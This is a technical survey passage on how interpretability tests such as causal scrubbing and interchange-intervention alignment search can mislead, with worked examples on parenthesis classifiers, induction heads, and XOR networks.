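Suppose two components each add noise with mean zero and variance s² to a network's output. If the two noise terms are always equal, their sum is twice either one and has variance 4s². If scrubbing takes the terms from two separate inputs, they become independent and their sum has variance 2s², so the scrubbed network looks less noisy than the real one. More generally, if the terms have correlation ρ, the real variance is 2s²(1 + ρ), while separate sampling always gives 2s². A hypothesis that leaves out the correlation therefore scores better when ρ is positive and worse when ρ is negative.

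Noise like this can come from polysemantic neurons, where one feature interferes with another. To test hypotheses about such neurons, Redwood's researchers treat the interference as an unimportant remainder. If the procedure takes the whole remainder from one other input, the interference affects different examples but reduces performance by about the same amount on average. Splitting the remainder in two and sampling the parts separately makes the average reduction smaller.

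This gain can cancel out the effect of a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis. If s² is 1 and the loss is squared error, separate sampling lowers the loss by 2. The hypothesis can then omit a useful mechanism whose removal raises the loss by 2 and still score 100%. Ignoring the correlation even makes the hypothesis more specific by the criterion of permitted replacements. When Redwood's researchers sampled parts of one activation separately in the parenthesis classifier, the score rose for what they considered bad reasons.

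### Information supplied by the hypothesis

In the cases so far, scrubbing removed something harmful, but it can also give a network information it never had. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a game in which a model sees a number and a mode, which is EASY half the time and HARD the other half. The model must either guess the last bit of the number's hash or answer "I don't know". The hash is a scrambled version of the number that looks random to anyone who cannot compute it.

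| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model cannot compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. A guess scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 in HARD mode. The model follows the best strategy, which is to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, for an average score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

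The false hypothesis is that the model gives its usual guess in EASY mode but the correct answer in HARD mode. The graph has a single output node, so causal scrubbing may replace an input with any other input for which the hypothesis gives the same answer. We assume the model guesses 0 and 1 equally often.

For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half of the permitted replacements are other HARD inputs with the answer 1, on which the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1, which is correct for the original HARD input and scores 10. The average on HARD inputs is therefore 5. On EASY inputs, half of the replacements preserve the model's guess and half change it to "I don't know", so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The scrubbed model's overall score is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the original 0.25. The size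 of the increase depends on the assumption about the guesses. If the model always guessed 0, the scrubbed score would be about 1.83.

The extra points come from the hypothesis. To determine which replacements it permits, the procedure needs the correct answer for every HARD input. It then picks EASY inputs on which the model's guess matches that answer, so the experimenter's computer in effect does the hashing for the model.

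Researchers would notice such a large jump if they checked whether the scrubbed score matches the original, but not if they checked only whether performance survived. A program searching for the highest score would favour the false hypothesis. Even checking for a match fails if the hypothesis also omits something useful and the two errors cancel out.

### Comparing results input by input

Cancellation works by averaging first and comparing afterwards. The obvious remedy is to compare the scrubbed and original results on each input and then average the sizes of the differences. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual inputs, and mentions that Redwood's researchers had begun to do so. For the three examples with exact numbers, the two calculations give:

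| Example | Difference between the averages | Average difference on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Returning one of two bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum with an offset | 0 | 1.0 |
| Guessing game | 2.375 | 2.875 |

The bit pairs and the offset now clearly fail the test. But two models can have the same error on an input and still give different outputs. A commenter on the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* imagined a model that outputs sin(x) on test data whose labels are all 0. If scrubbing changed the output to cos(x), the mean squared error over a full cycle would stay the same. Comparing errors input by input would reveal this change, since at x = 0 the error is 0 for sine and 1 for cosine. It would not reveal a change from sin(x) to −sin(x), because the squared error is the same for every x.

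The commenter proposed measuring the scrubbed output's distance from the original output instead of from the labels. One of Redwood's researchers replied that the choice of metric determines which question is being answered. If the distance is measured from the labels, the question is why the model does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly. Someone who wants to know why the model outputs sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x).

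For models that output probabilities, the usual distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the evaluators suspected that an average KL divergence could still allow cancellation. A commenter correctly answered that this depends on what one compares. If one compares the two networks' outputs on each input, no negative values can cancel the positive ones, so the average is zero only if the outputs always agree. But this measure also penalises a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random interference, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation must cover noise.

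An average distance can still hide inputs on which a hypothesis fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, each on a million pairs of original and replacement inputs. For the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the KL divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 but exceeded 9.25 in the worst 1% of pairs and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may matter mainly in romantic contexts. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions also did much worse on some inputs than on average. The third circuit, which completes a year with a later one, did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The researchers paired inputs more freely than the original studies had, which makes the test harsher, but all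 the inputs were ordinary examples of the tasks.

Faithfulness scores on single inputs can also be misleading. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt, found the usual normalised faithfulness score unstable and proposed a replacement. A ratio like f becomes huge or changes sign when the model and the empty circuit score almost the same, which is more likely on one prompt than on an average over many. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that agreement on one input is weak evidence about the algorithm, since two very different functions can have the same value at one point. Adding correct connections to a circuit can also temporarily worsen its output on that input. Researchers still need results for each input, but they should judge the hypothesis on many inputs.

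The result on each input also depends on how strictly the test applies the hypothesis. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, each a set of connections between components, from five language models for a simple copying task. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in it, including those that the circuit leaves out. This practice raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

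### Components that offset each other on every input

No comparison of outputs detects components whose effects cancel on each input. The Redwood researcher who answered the question about sin(x) gave the example of a model with three components:

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

An account that includes only the first component gives the right output for every x, so both its error and its distance from the original output are zero. But it omits a second copy of the mechanism and a component that inhibits it. Someone relying on this account would expect removing the inhibiting component to change nothing, but the output would double. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) similarly points out that a faithful circuit can still lack important components, including ones that reduce performance.

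By default, causal scrubbing gives the two omitted components the same random input, z, so they contribute sin(z) − sin(z) = 0, and the hypothesis passes despite the omission. If they received separate random inputs, their contributions would no longer cancel, and the mean squared distance from the original output over full cycles of the sine would be 1. But an analyst could then merge the two components into one node, which always outputs zero, and the hypothesis would pass again. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add the missing detail to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes.

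## What happens to scores as a hypothesis becomes more specific

Adding a claim to a hypothesis lets causal scrubbing make more replacements, but the extra replacements should lower the score only if the claim is at least partly wrong. In the parity network, the hypothesis with the true pairing scored 100%, as did the one that treated the whole network as a single node. Hypotheses about trained networks are rarely exactly right, so their scores usually fall as researchers add detail. Redwood Research measured this in two small transformers, one that classifies strings of parentheses and one that predicts ordinary text.

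### Three claims about parentheses

The parenthesis classifier has three layers with two attention heads each. *Causal Scrubbing* reports tests of three claims about it:

1. Three heads pass the important information directly to the output: two counting heads, which check the counts and the first symbol, and a depth head, which checks the nesting depth.
2. The counting heads use only what the network holds at the first parenthesis. A head in the first layer has stored the proportion of opening parentheses there, and the input itself shows whether the string starts with an opening one.
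3. The depth head uses every position in the string, and at each one it receives the information whether the depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

Claim 1 covers what the three heads compute, while claims 2 and 3 cover where they get their information.

| Claims tested | Strings mixed in one run | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | up to 45 | 84% |
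| 1, 2 and 3 | up to 51 | 72% |

Under claim 1 alone, a counting head can take its activation from any string with the same result on the counting check. All of the head's inputs still come from that one string, so they are consistent with each other. Claim 2 allows the procedure to take the proportion from one string, the first symbol from another and the rest from random strings. Claim 3 gives the depth head a separate string for each position.

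This affects the depth head most, because it checks for a violation anywhere in the string and one false alarm is enough. If each of 40 positions had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, 55% of balanced strings would contain at least one. In Redwood's test of claim 3, the scrubbed model called far too many balanced strings unbalanced. A small inaccuracy in a claim can therefore lower the score a lot when the test applies the claim 40 times in one run.

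Errors in different claims also compound. Claim 2 alone lowers the score by 5 points and claim 3 alone lowers it by 9. If these drops added up, the full hypothesis would score 79%, but it scores 72%.

A high score for a detailed hypothesis supports some of its claims more than others. Redwood's researchers repeated the test of claims 1 and 2 with the first-layer head's output taken from a random string, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%. Only those four points are evidence that the head supplies the proportion.

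Scores can also change when the amount of detail stays about the same. In an earlier version of claim 1, the counting heads checked only for equal counts, and the score was 88%. Adding the check on the first symbol raised it to 93%. The new version no longer allows replacing a string that passes both checks with one that has equal counts but starts with a closing parenthesis, but it does allow replacing the latter with a string that has unequal counts. Neither version allows every replacement that the other does, so the five-point gain is evidence that the claim became more accurate, not vaguer. The researchers note that they could not have known from the first score that anything was missing.

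### What 72% means

The percentages also depend on what counts as 0%. Redwood set 0% at the loss with shuffled labels, which is 4.30 because the classifier is very confident and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of "balanced", regardless of the string, would give a loss of 0.57. On Redwood's scale this prediction would score 87%, well above the full hypothesis.

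Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, warn that with a confident network "even a poor hypothesis will recover near 100%". They suggest using the loss of a fixed prediction as the zero point instead. On that scale, the four scores in the table become about 48%, 8%, −19% and −113%. The order is the same, but a reader would not conclude from the new scores that the network is mostly explained.

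But they do not show that the full hypothesis is worthless, because the scrubbed model still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". One of Redwood's researchers expects that adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the fixed prediction.

### Amending the account of induction heads

An induction head continues repeated patterns of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input. If "ley" followed "urs" earlier in a text and the text now ends in "urs", the head predicts "ley" again. Like any attention head, it forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best.

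*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tests a simple account of how this works in a model with two attention layers. In this account, a previous-token head in the first layer adds to "ley" the information that "urs" came before it. The induction head's key comes only from this information, its query only from the current token, and its value only from the token to be copied.

The researchers set 0% at the loss when the model's two induction heads run on an unrelated text, and 100% at the normal loss. They tested only texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The table's first three columns give the score when the test restricts only the queries, only the keys or only the values of the induction heads, and the last column gives the score when it restricts all three.

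| Account | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Three-token window | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Unrestricted heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Fixed self-attention | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Fixed self-attention with exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Every amended account lets through some information that the simple one excludes. The question is whether it also explains what that information is for.

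Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. The average-attention hypothesis lets all of these heads contribute, but takes their attention patterns from an unrelated text. It therefore implies that the induction heads do not rely on how the first-layer heads vary their attention with context. This is nearly right for the values, whose score rises to 97%, but it leaves much unexplained for the queries and keys.

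The next hypothesis, the **three-token window**, lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. It was proposed because an induction head might respond more strongly when several tokens match, and three was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the effect. But the hypothesis would score the same if the head used the extra tokens for something else, so the gain mainly shows where useful information is. The proposed reason is plausible, since Saanum (2025) later found that some induction heads in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, do take into account which tokens came before the repeated one.

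The researchers then stopped restricting the previous-token head and three first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current token. This produced the best score, 91%, but explained the least, because they had identified four heads that carry information without specifying what those heads contribute. They were happy with the score but thought the hypothesis was not specific enough.

**Fixed self-attention** replaces that exemption with the claim that the three heads matter only through the output they would have if they always attended to the current token. A first-layer head receives only the tokens themselves, so attending to an earlier copy of a token has the same result as attending to the current one. The procedure takes the rest of the heads' output from an unrelated text. The query score falls only from 98% to 97%, so the claim explains nearly everything the three heads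 contributed to the queries. It is also about as detailed as the three-token window, which scored only 87% on queries. This is the clearest gain in explanation in the series, even though the overall score is five points below the best.

Most of those five points come from the keys, because the account again restricts the previous-token head to its average attention. That head sometimes looks elsewhere, for example after "a" or "an" or next to certain quotation marks. The last account therefore sorts positions into typical and atypical groups and swaps the head's attention patterns only within each group. This recovers half of the gap in the key score. The researchers call the rule clearly somewhat wrong, because different exceptions shift the head's attention in different ways. A longer list of exceptions might recover more, but the score would not account for the list's length.

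Even the account that scores 86% describes only which information reaches the induction heads. Each node in its interpretation graph passes on what it receives, so the test does not check whether the heads compare tokens and copy the match. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread also makes claims about what the heads do, describing an induction head for poetry that matches tokens only loosely. The looseness is entirely in the queries and keys, and the head copies literally from the position it selects. This fits the pattern in Redwood's small model, where the hypothesis needed one amendment for the values but several for the queries and keys.

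### Comparing hypotheses by score

A hypothesis's score is meaningful only when considered together with how specific the hypothesis is. Judged by score alone, claim 1 about parentheses is a better explanation than all three claims together, and exempting four heads is better than saying what three of them do. Both conclusions are wrong for anyone who wants to know how the network works. Scores can be compared fairly and directly only between hypotheses that are about equally specific, such as the two versions of claim 1.

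When a more specific hypothesis scores higher, an apparent exception to this rule, the increase can be misleading. In the parenthesis study, an early version of claim 3 scored 77%. The researchers made it more specific by splitting the depth head's input at each position into several parts, and the score rose to 84%. They attributed the rise to sampling the parts separately, which diluted a signal that the hypothesis had left out.

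Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues apply a similar rule to hypotheses about which paths through a network matter. Given the same data and the same number of paths, they generally prefer the hypothesis that leaves less of the effect unexplained. In a two-layer model with the same design as Redwood's, a simple account of induction explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths through the first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%. Neither figure can be compared with the 35% Redwood reported for its own simple account, because the two studies used different selections of text and measured the error differently.

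The number of paths is only a rough measure of specificity, and two tests can give the same circuit very different scores. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference in their own test. Alexandre Variengien, one of its discoverers, later applied causal scrubbing to it. When he let the MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers, carry information along every path in the circuit, it kept 50% of the logit difference. When he allowed only direct connections between most of the heads, it kept 22%. Results varied widely between sentences, though he thought 100 sentences were enough to interpret the averages.

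Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. Activations from other sentences disrupt this behaviour more than average activations do, and causal scrubbing tests the paths between components, whereas the original test only selected components. The stricter test therefore tests a more specific hypothesis, even though both concern "the circuit". He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the original claims.

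Researchers can also report the whole trade-off instead of a single score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) does this for GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. It measures faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often the network and a proposed algorithm give the same output after corresponding internal values are swapped in both.

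The hypothesis that a layer holds the total X + Y + Z was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it means only that part of the layer's activations determines the answer. More informative hypotheses did worse in the middle of the network. Up to the fourth layer, separate parts of the activations held X, Y and Z. Between the fourth and eleventh layers, the hypothesis that the network had already added X and Y was only partly accurate.

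The researchers therefore allowed a hypothesis to include different claims about different inputs, and no claim about intermediate steps for some inputs. They call the number of inputs with a substantive claim the strength of the hypothesis. On this task and another involving Boolean logic, Pîslar and colleagues found that combined hypotheses were stronger than the original ones at every required level of accuracy. Plotting the greatest strength possible at each level shows when a high score comes from claiming little. But strength measures how many inputs a hypothesis covers, not how detailed its claims are, so it would not distinguish a three-step account of every input from a ten-step one.

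### The dispute over low scores

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later reviewed the work in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing*. He still considered its metric by far the most reasonable, and thought the work had mainly shown that existing explanations were poor. Induction heads, for instance, were not the simple circuit many people had claimed. In his view, the method makes explanations look bad "because they actually are unimpressive", which gave researchers little reason to adopt it. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publication, and he was glad it had. He doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy.

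A commenter in the same thread agreed that the method usually shows explanations to be unfaithful, but gave exceptions. The commenter had tested published accounts of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and these "held up quite well". Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. These cases show that detailed explanations can pass such tests. They do not contradict Shlegeris, whose claim concerned larger networks.

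Part of the disagreement about induction heads arises because researchers use one name for hypotheses of different specificity. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a mechanism, found in two-layer models, from a behaviour, which researchers identify by running a model on repeated random tokens. A head can show the behaviour without using the simple mechanism. Redwood's 35% figure is evidence that the mechanism doesn't fully explain two heads, but it isn't evidence against the existence of heads that continue repeated patterns.

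In the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda disagree about what a low score is evidence of. Nanda's best example was the attention head analysed in *Copy Suppression*, a study he had mentored. Restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss across ordinary text, but a more specific account of how the head forms its queries preserved only 30–40%.

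Nanda suggested that replacements can lower a score even if an explanation is basically right, because they put the network in states it never normally encounters. For example, one head may partly cancel another, and replacing only one of them disrupts that cancellation. His critics asked why one should blame the replacements when the explanation might be wrong. By the logic of causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that doesn't mention the cancellation is wrong about that part of the network. But the omission could be minor, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it is. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the network around the explanation to see how much performance returns, though he expected problems with that too.

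The critics also thought that even 77% was far too low. A weak language model already achieves most of what a strong one does, measured against a baseline in which a component always gives its average output. An explanation could therefore score highly while missing everything that makes the strong model better. One critic estimated that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5. Nanda found this compelling but replied that the models probably differ most in a few crucial places, where only one of them gets something right. If so, a score averaged over all text is a poor guide to whether an explanation covers those places.

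## Matching an algorithm to a network when the encoding is left open

Some researchers start with an algorithm that would solve a task, then search the network's activations for places that might hold its intermediate results. The algorithm can be very detailed, but the hypothesis usually leaves open how the network encodes those results, so the search chooses the encoding. A search with enough freedom can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, so a detailed hypothesis that passes this test may still be coarse.

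### Intervening on the network and on the algorithm

The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction. It treats the network and the algorithm as two graphs on which one can intervene, by fixing a node at some value and letting the later nodes react. A translation, τ, turns each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as

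τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both procedures always give the same result.

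Their main example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used with infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair does, and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. If the objects are single bits, a network could begin with four units:

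max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first two units are both zero when x₁ and x₂ match, and they differ otherwise. So τ translates "the first two units are equal" as "B₁ is true". On the input 0111, the first pair differs and the second matches, and the network outputs "no". If an experimenter sets the first two units to zero, the network outputs "yes". Translating to the algorithm first and then making B₁ true gives the same result, because B₂ is already true and the algorithm's output also changes to "yes".

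In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces part of the base activations with those from the source. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm, giving the corresponding variable the value it has on the source input. IIA, the measure that Pîslar and colleagues used, is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Nobody has to write down what the activations mean, because the source input determines the new value in both the network and the algorithm.

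Many of these swaps should change the answer, unlike the replacements in causal scrubbing. But like loss recovered, IIA needs a baseline. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%, so an IIA of 80% is only three fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect match.

### Searching for the encoding

In the example above, each variable has its own units, which is rare in trained networks. Suppose a network stores two variables, a and b, in two neurons that hold a + b and a − b. Swapping either neuron's value changes both variables. Rotating the coordinate axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that encodes a and another that encodes b, so an experimenter can swap a alone.

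An alignment map, φ, rewrites all of a layer's activations, h, as an equally long list of new coordinates, φ(h), without losing information. The experimenter assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm and copies their values from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. The inverse map, φ⁻¹, then turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

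Distributed alignment search learns the map by gradient descent. The network stays fixed while the search adjusts φ until the outputs after swaps match those of the algorithm. In its usual form the map is a rotation, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, describes the search as learning a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular to one another. If the columns have length 1, a swap is

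h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

This replaces the part of the activations that lies along the k learned directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The extra freedom can be necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier experiments in which researchers could not match the equality algorithm to sets of neurons in a trained network, but could match it after rotating a layer.

### How an open encoding makes a hypothesis coarse

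The hypothesis "this layer encodes whether the first two objects match" specifies a variable and a layer, but not the map between the layer's activations and the variable. If a search chooses that map, the experiment tests only whether some map in a given family produces the right outputs. Adding maps to the family makes the test easier to pass, so the hypothesis becomes coarser even though its wording and interpretation graph stay the same.

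Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. A circuit receives four bits and computes two values: D₁, which is whether the first pair matches, and D₂, which is the final answer to the equality task. It computes D₂ in a single step, and its output copies D₂ and ignores D₁. So the circuit has no separate value for the second pair, and it never compares B₁ with B₂.

An alignment map can nevertheless find both variables. It keeps D₁ as the first coordinate, which is B₁, and uses "D₁ equals D₂" as the second. The second coordinate always has the value of B₂, because the final answer is whether B₁ equals B₂. Suppose the first pair differs and the second matches on the base input, while the first pair matches on the source input:

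| Stage | Values in the circuit (D₁, D₂) | New coordinates (B₁, B₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| After swapping B₁ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To convert the new coordinates back into circuit values, the inverse map must make D₂ equal to D₁, so it sets D₂ to 1. The output copies D₂, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. All other swaps work too, so the IIA is 100%. But the inverse map, not the circuit, made the comparison. Someone who relied on this result and changed D₁ directly would see no effect on the output.

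*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a table of a network's inputs and outputs, written as a model with two nodes, already counts as a causal abstraction of the network. Such a table obviously leaves out the inside of the network. An algorithm with several steps can be compatible with just as many mechanisms if the map between it and the network is free enough, though this is less obvious.

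### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for maps of unlimited complexity. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that clearly lead to it.
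4. The network has a neuron for every node of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If these hold, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under interchange interventions, whatever the network really does.

The proof builds the alignment map layer by layer. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activation patterns, but there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each pattern its own code number in every coordinate, so that any one coordinate identifies the whole pattern. By the second assumption, the pattern identifies the input, so each coordinate contains enough information to compute any variable of the algorithm. The spare coordinate preserves the information that later layers need.

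A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs into a combination that no ordinary run produces. The code numbers still identify the input each part came from, which determines what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. The inverse map must send this combination to a pattern of activations, but the choice of pattern is still open. The third assumption and the continuity of the network guarantee that uncountably many patterns lead to each answer, so the proof chooses an unused one that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

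The map is thus a huge lookup table that contains the algorithm's answer for every possible swap, along with activations that make the network output that answer. As in the guessing game with hashes, the answers come from the experimenter's side of the test.

The parity network from the discussion of causal scrubbing shows how much the proof depends on the second assumption. The layer with P and Q holds only two bits, so the 16 inputs share four activation patterns. No map can recover x₁ ⊕ x₃ from these patterns, so the false pairing cannot reach an IIA of 100%. If the layer also carried the four original bits, this obstacle would disappear. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, and they found no collisions in the small networks they trained. So large networks usually contain plenty of unused information about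 the input that a map could draw on.

### Random networks as a control

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest treated single neurons as the coordinates, the next were rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

Their first task was hierarchical equality with four objects, each a list of four numbers. The trained networks had three layers and were right more than 99% of the time. The apparent location of the variables depended on the family of maps. With the reversible networks, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs was nearly perfect in every layer. With rotations, it fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher who tried only rotations would naturally conclude that the two comparisons are available early on and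 that the network has combined them by the third layer.

The same complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because a random network does not satisfy its fifth assumption. The evidence that a map can supply an ability the network lacks is therefore empirical.

The second task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate step, recording which of the two names is repeated, and then outputs the other name. Sutter and his co-authors looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task, but the maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained versions of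 the two smallest models scored lower than the random ones.

A network that cannot do the task can still score well on IIA, because IIA measures outputs after swaps, and after a swap the inverse map can produce activations that give the expected output. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and a random network gives its usual poor answer. The network's ordinary accuracy is therefore worth reporting alongside the IIA.

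Random networks are also a useful control. If a search finds an algorithm equally well before and after training, its success is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. The IIA of rotations rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

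Two results limit how far the theorem applies in practice. On the equality task, the researchers tried a strange algorithm that copies the first object to an intermediate node and computes the answer from there. IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even in trained networks. The researchers attribute this to the maps lacking capacity, since the information did seem to be present. On the sentence task, the maps scored poorly when the training and test sentences used different names, so they had learned something about particular names instead of a general encoding.

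### The case for linear maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network encodes each variable along one direction, or a small set of directions, in activation space. One argument for it is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. An elaborate map might extract information from a complicated encoding that the network itself can't use.

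A linear map also cannot do much of the computation itself. In the circuit that copies D₂, swapping B₁ has to raise D₂ from 0 to 1 on some inputs and lower it from 1 to 0 on others, even when the source and base differ only in D₁. A linear swap changes D₂ by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base, so it cannot do both. Every linear map therefore fails on this circuit, which is the correct result.

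Restricting the search to linear maps can miss the algorithm if a network uses another encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A rotation cannot separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, though such models do have features that need several dimensions at once. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which linear maps may miss what the network does, unrestricted maps let researchers find any algorithm they look for, and there is no principled way to choose something in between. They leaned towards linear maps because the scores followed the model's performance, but admitted that they could not justify this preference formally.

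Linear maps can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can connect a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that steers the output, even though the two are unrelated in the network. In the first example, a language model chooses between "is" and "are". The activation for grammatical number is n, and the model outputs "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. An extra neuron, g, is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but no later layer uses it.

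"The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so let n be −0.5 for both. Suppose we copy a single coordinate halfway between the two axes, (g + n)/√2, from "the woman" to "the man". The values of g differ by 2, and the swap spreads this difference equally over both axes, so g and n each rise by 1. n is now 0.5, and the model writes "are". A researcher could conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the number of the verb, although the gender neuron has no influence on anything.

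The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated clusters along the first direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates were enough to make gender control verb number in the language model Pythia-1B.

Their other main case was a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. Replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly larger family of maps succeeded. They then removed the two dimensions they had found, to check whether the model used them. Accuracy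 fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They could also use the same carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

This is strong evidence against the variable they had located, but not against the model having a carry variable at all, since it might encode one non-linearly. The removal test isn't decisive on its own either, because networks can compensate for missing components. Limiting the size of a linear map's effect, as Sun and Toneva do in their definition of a representation, would prevent the map from amplifying a weak signal, but it would not rule out the example with "the man" and "the woman", where a rotation is enough.

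### Many perfect accounts of one small network

Ambiguity remains even when the coordinates are the neurons themselves. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive or of two bits. The network was small enough for them to list every possible explanation.

They first ran each possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed the exclusive or perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate so that the gates fitted together and matched the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, and more than 45,000 in total.

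Many algorithms can match the same network, partly because nobody has fixed how a neuron encodes "true". A neuron that adds two input bits has the value 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. If values above 0.5 count as true, the neuron computes "or". If only values above 1.5 count, it computes "and". Both readings fit the activations, and they can lead to different accounts of what the next neuron does with the result.

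They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and testing every assignment of the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 minimal assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where the network implemented it. The two candidates were also a small sample of the 56 formulas of the permitted depth that compute the exclusive or.

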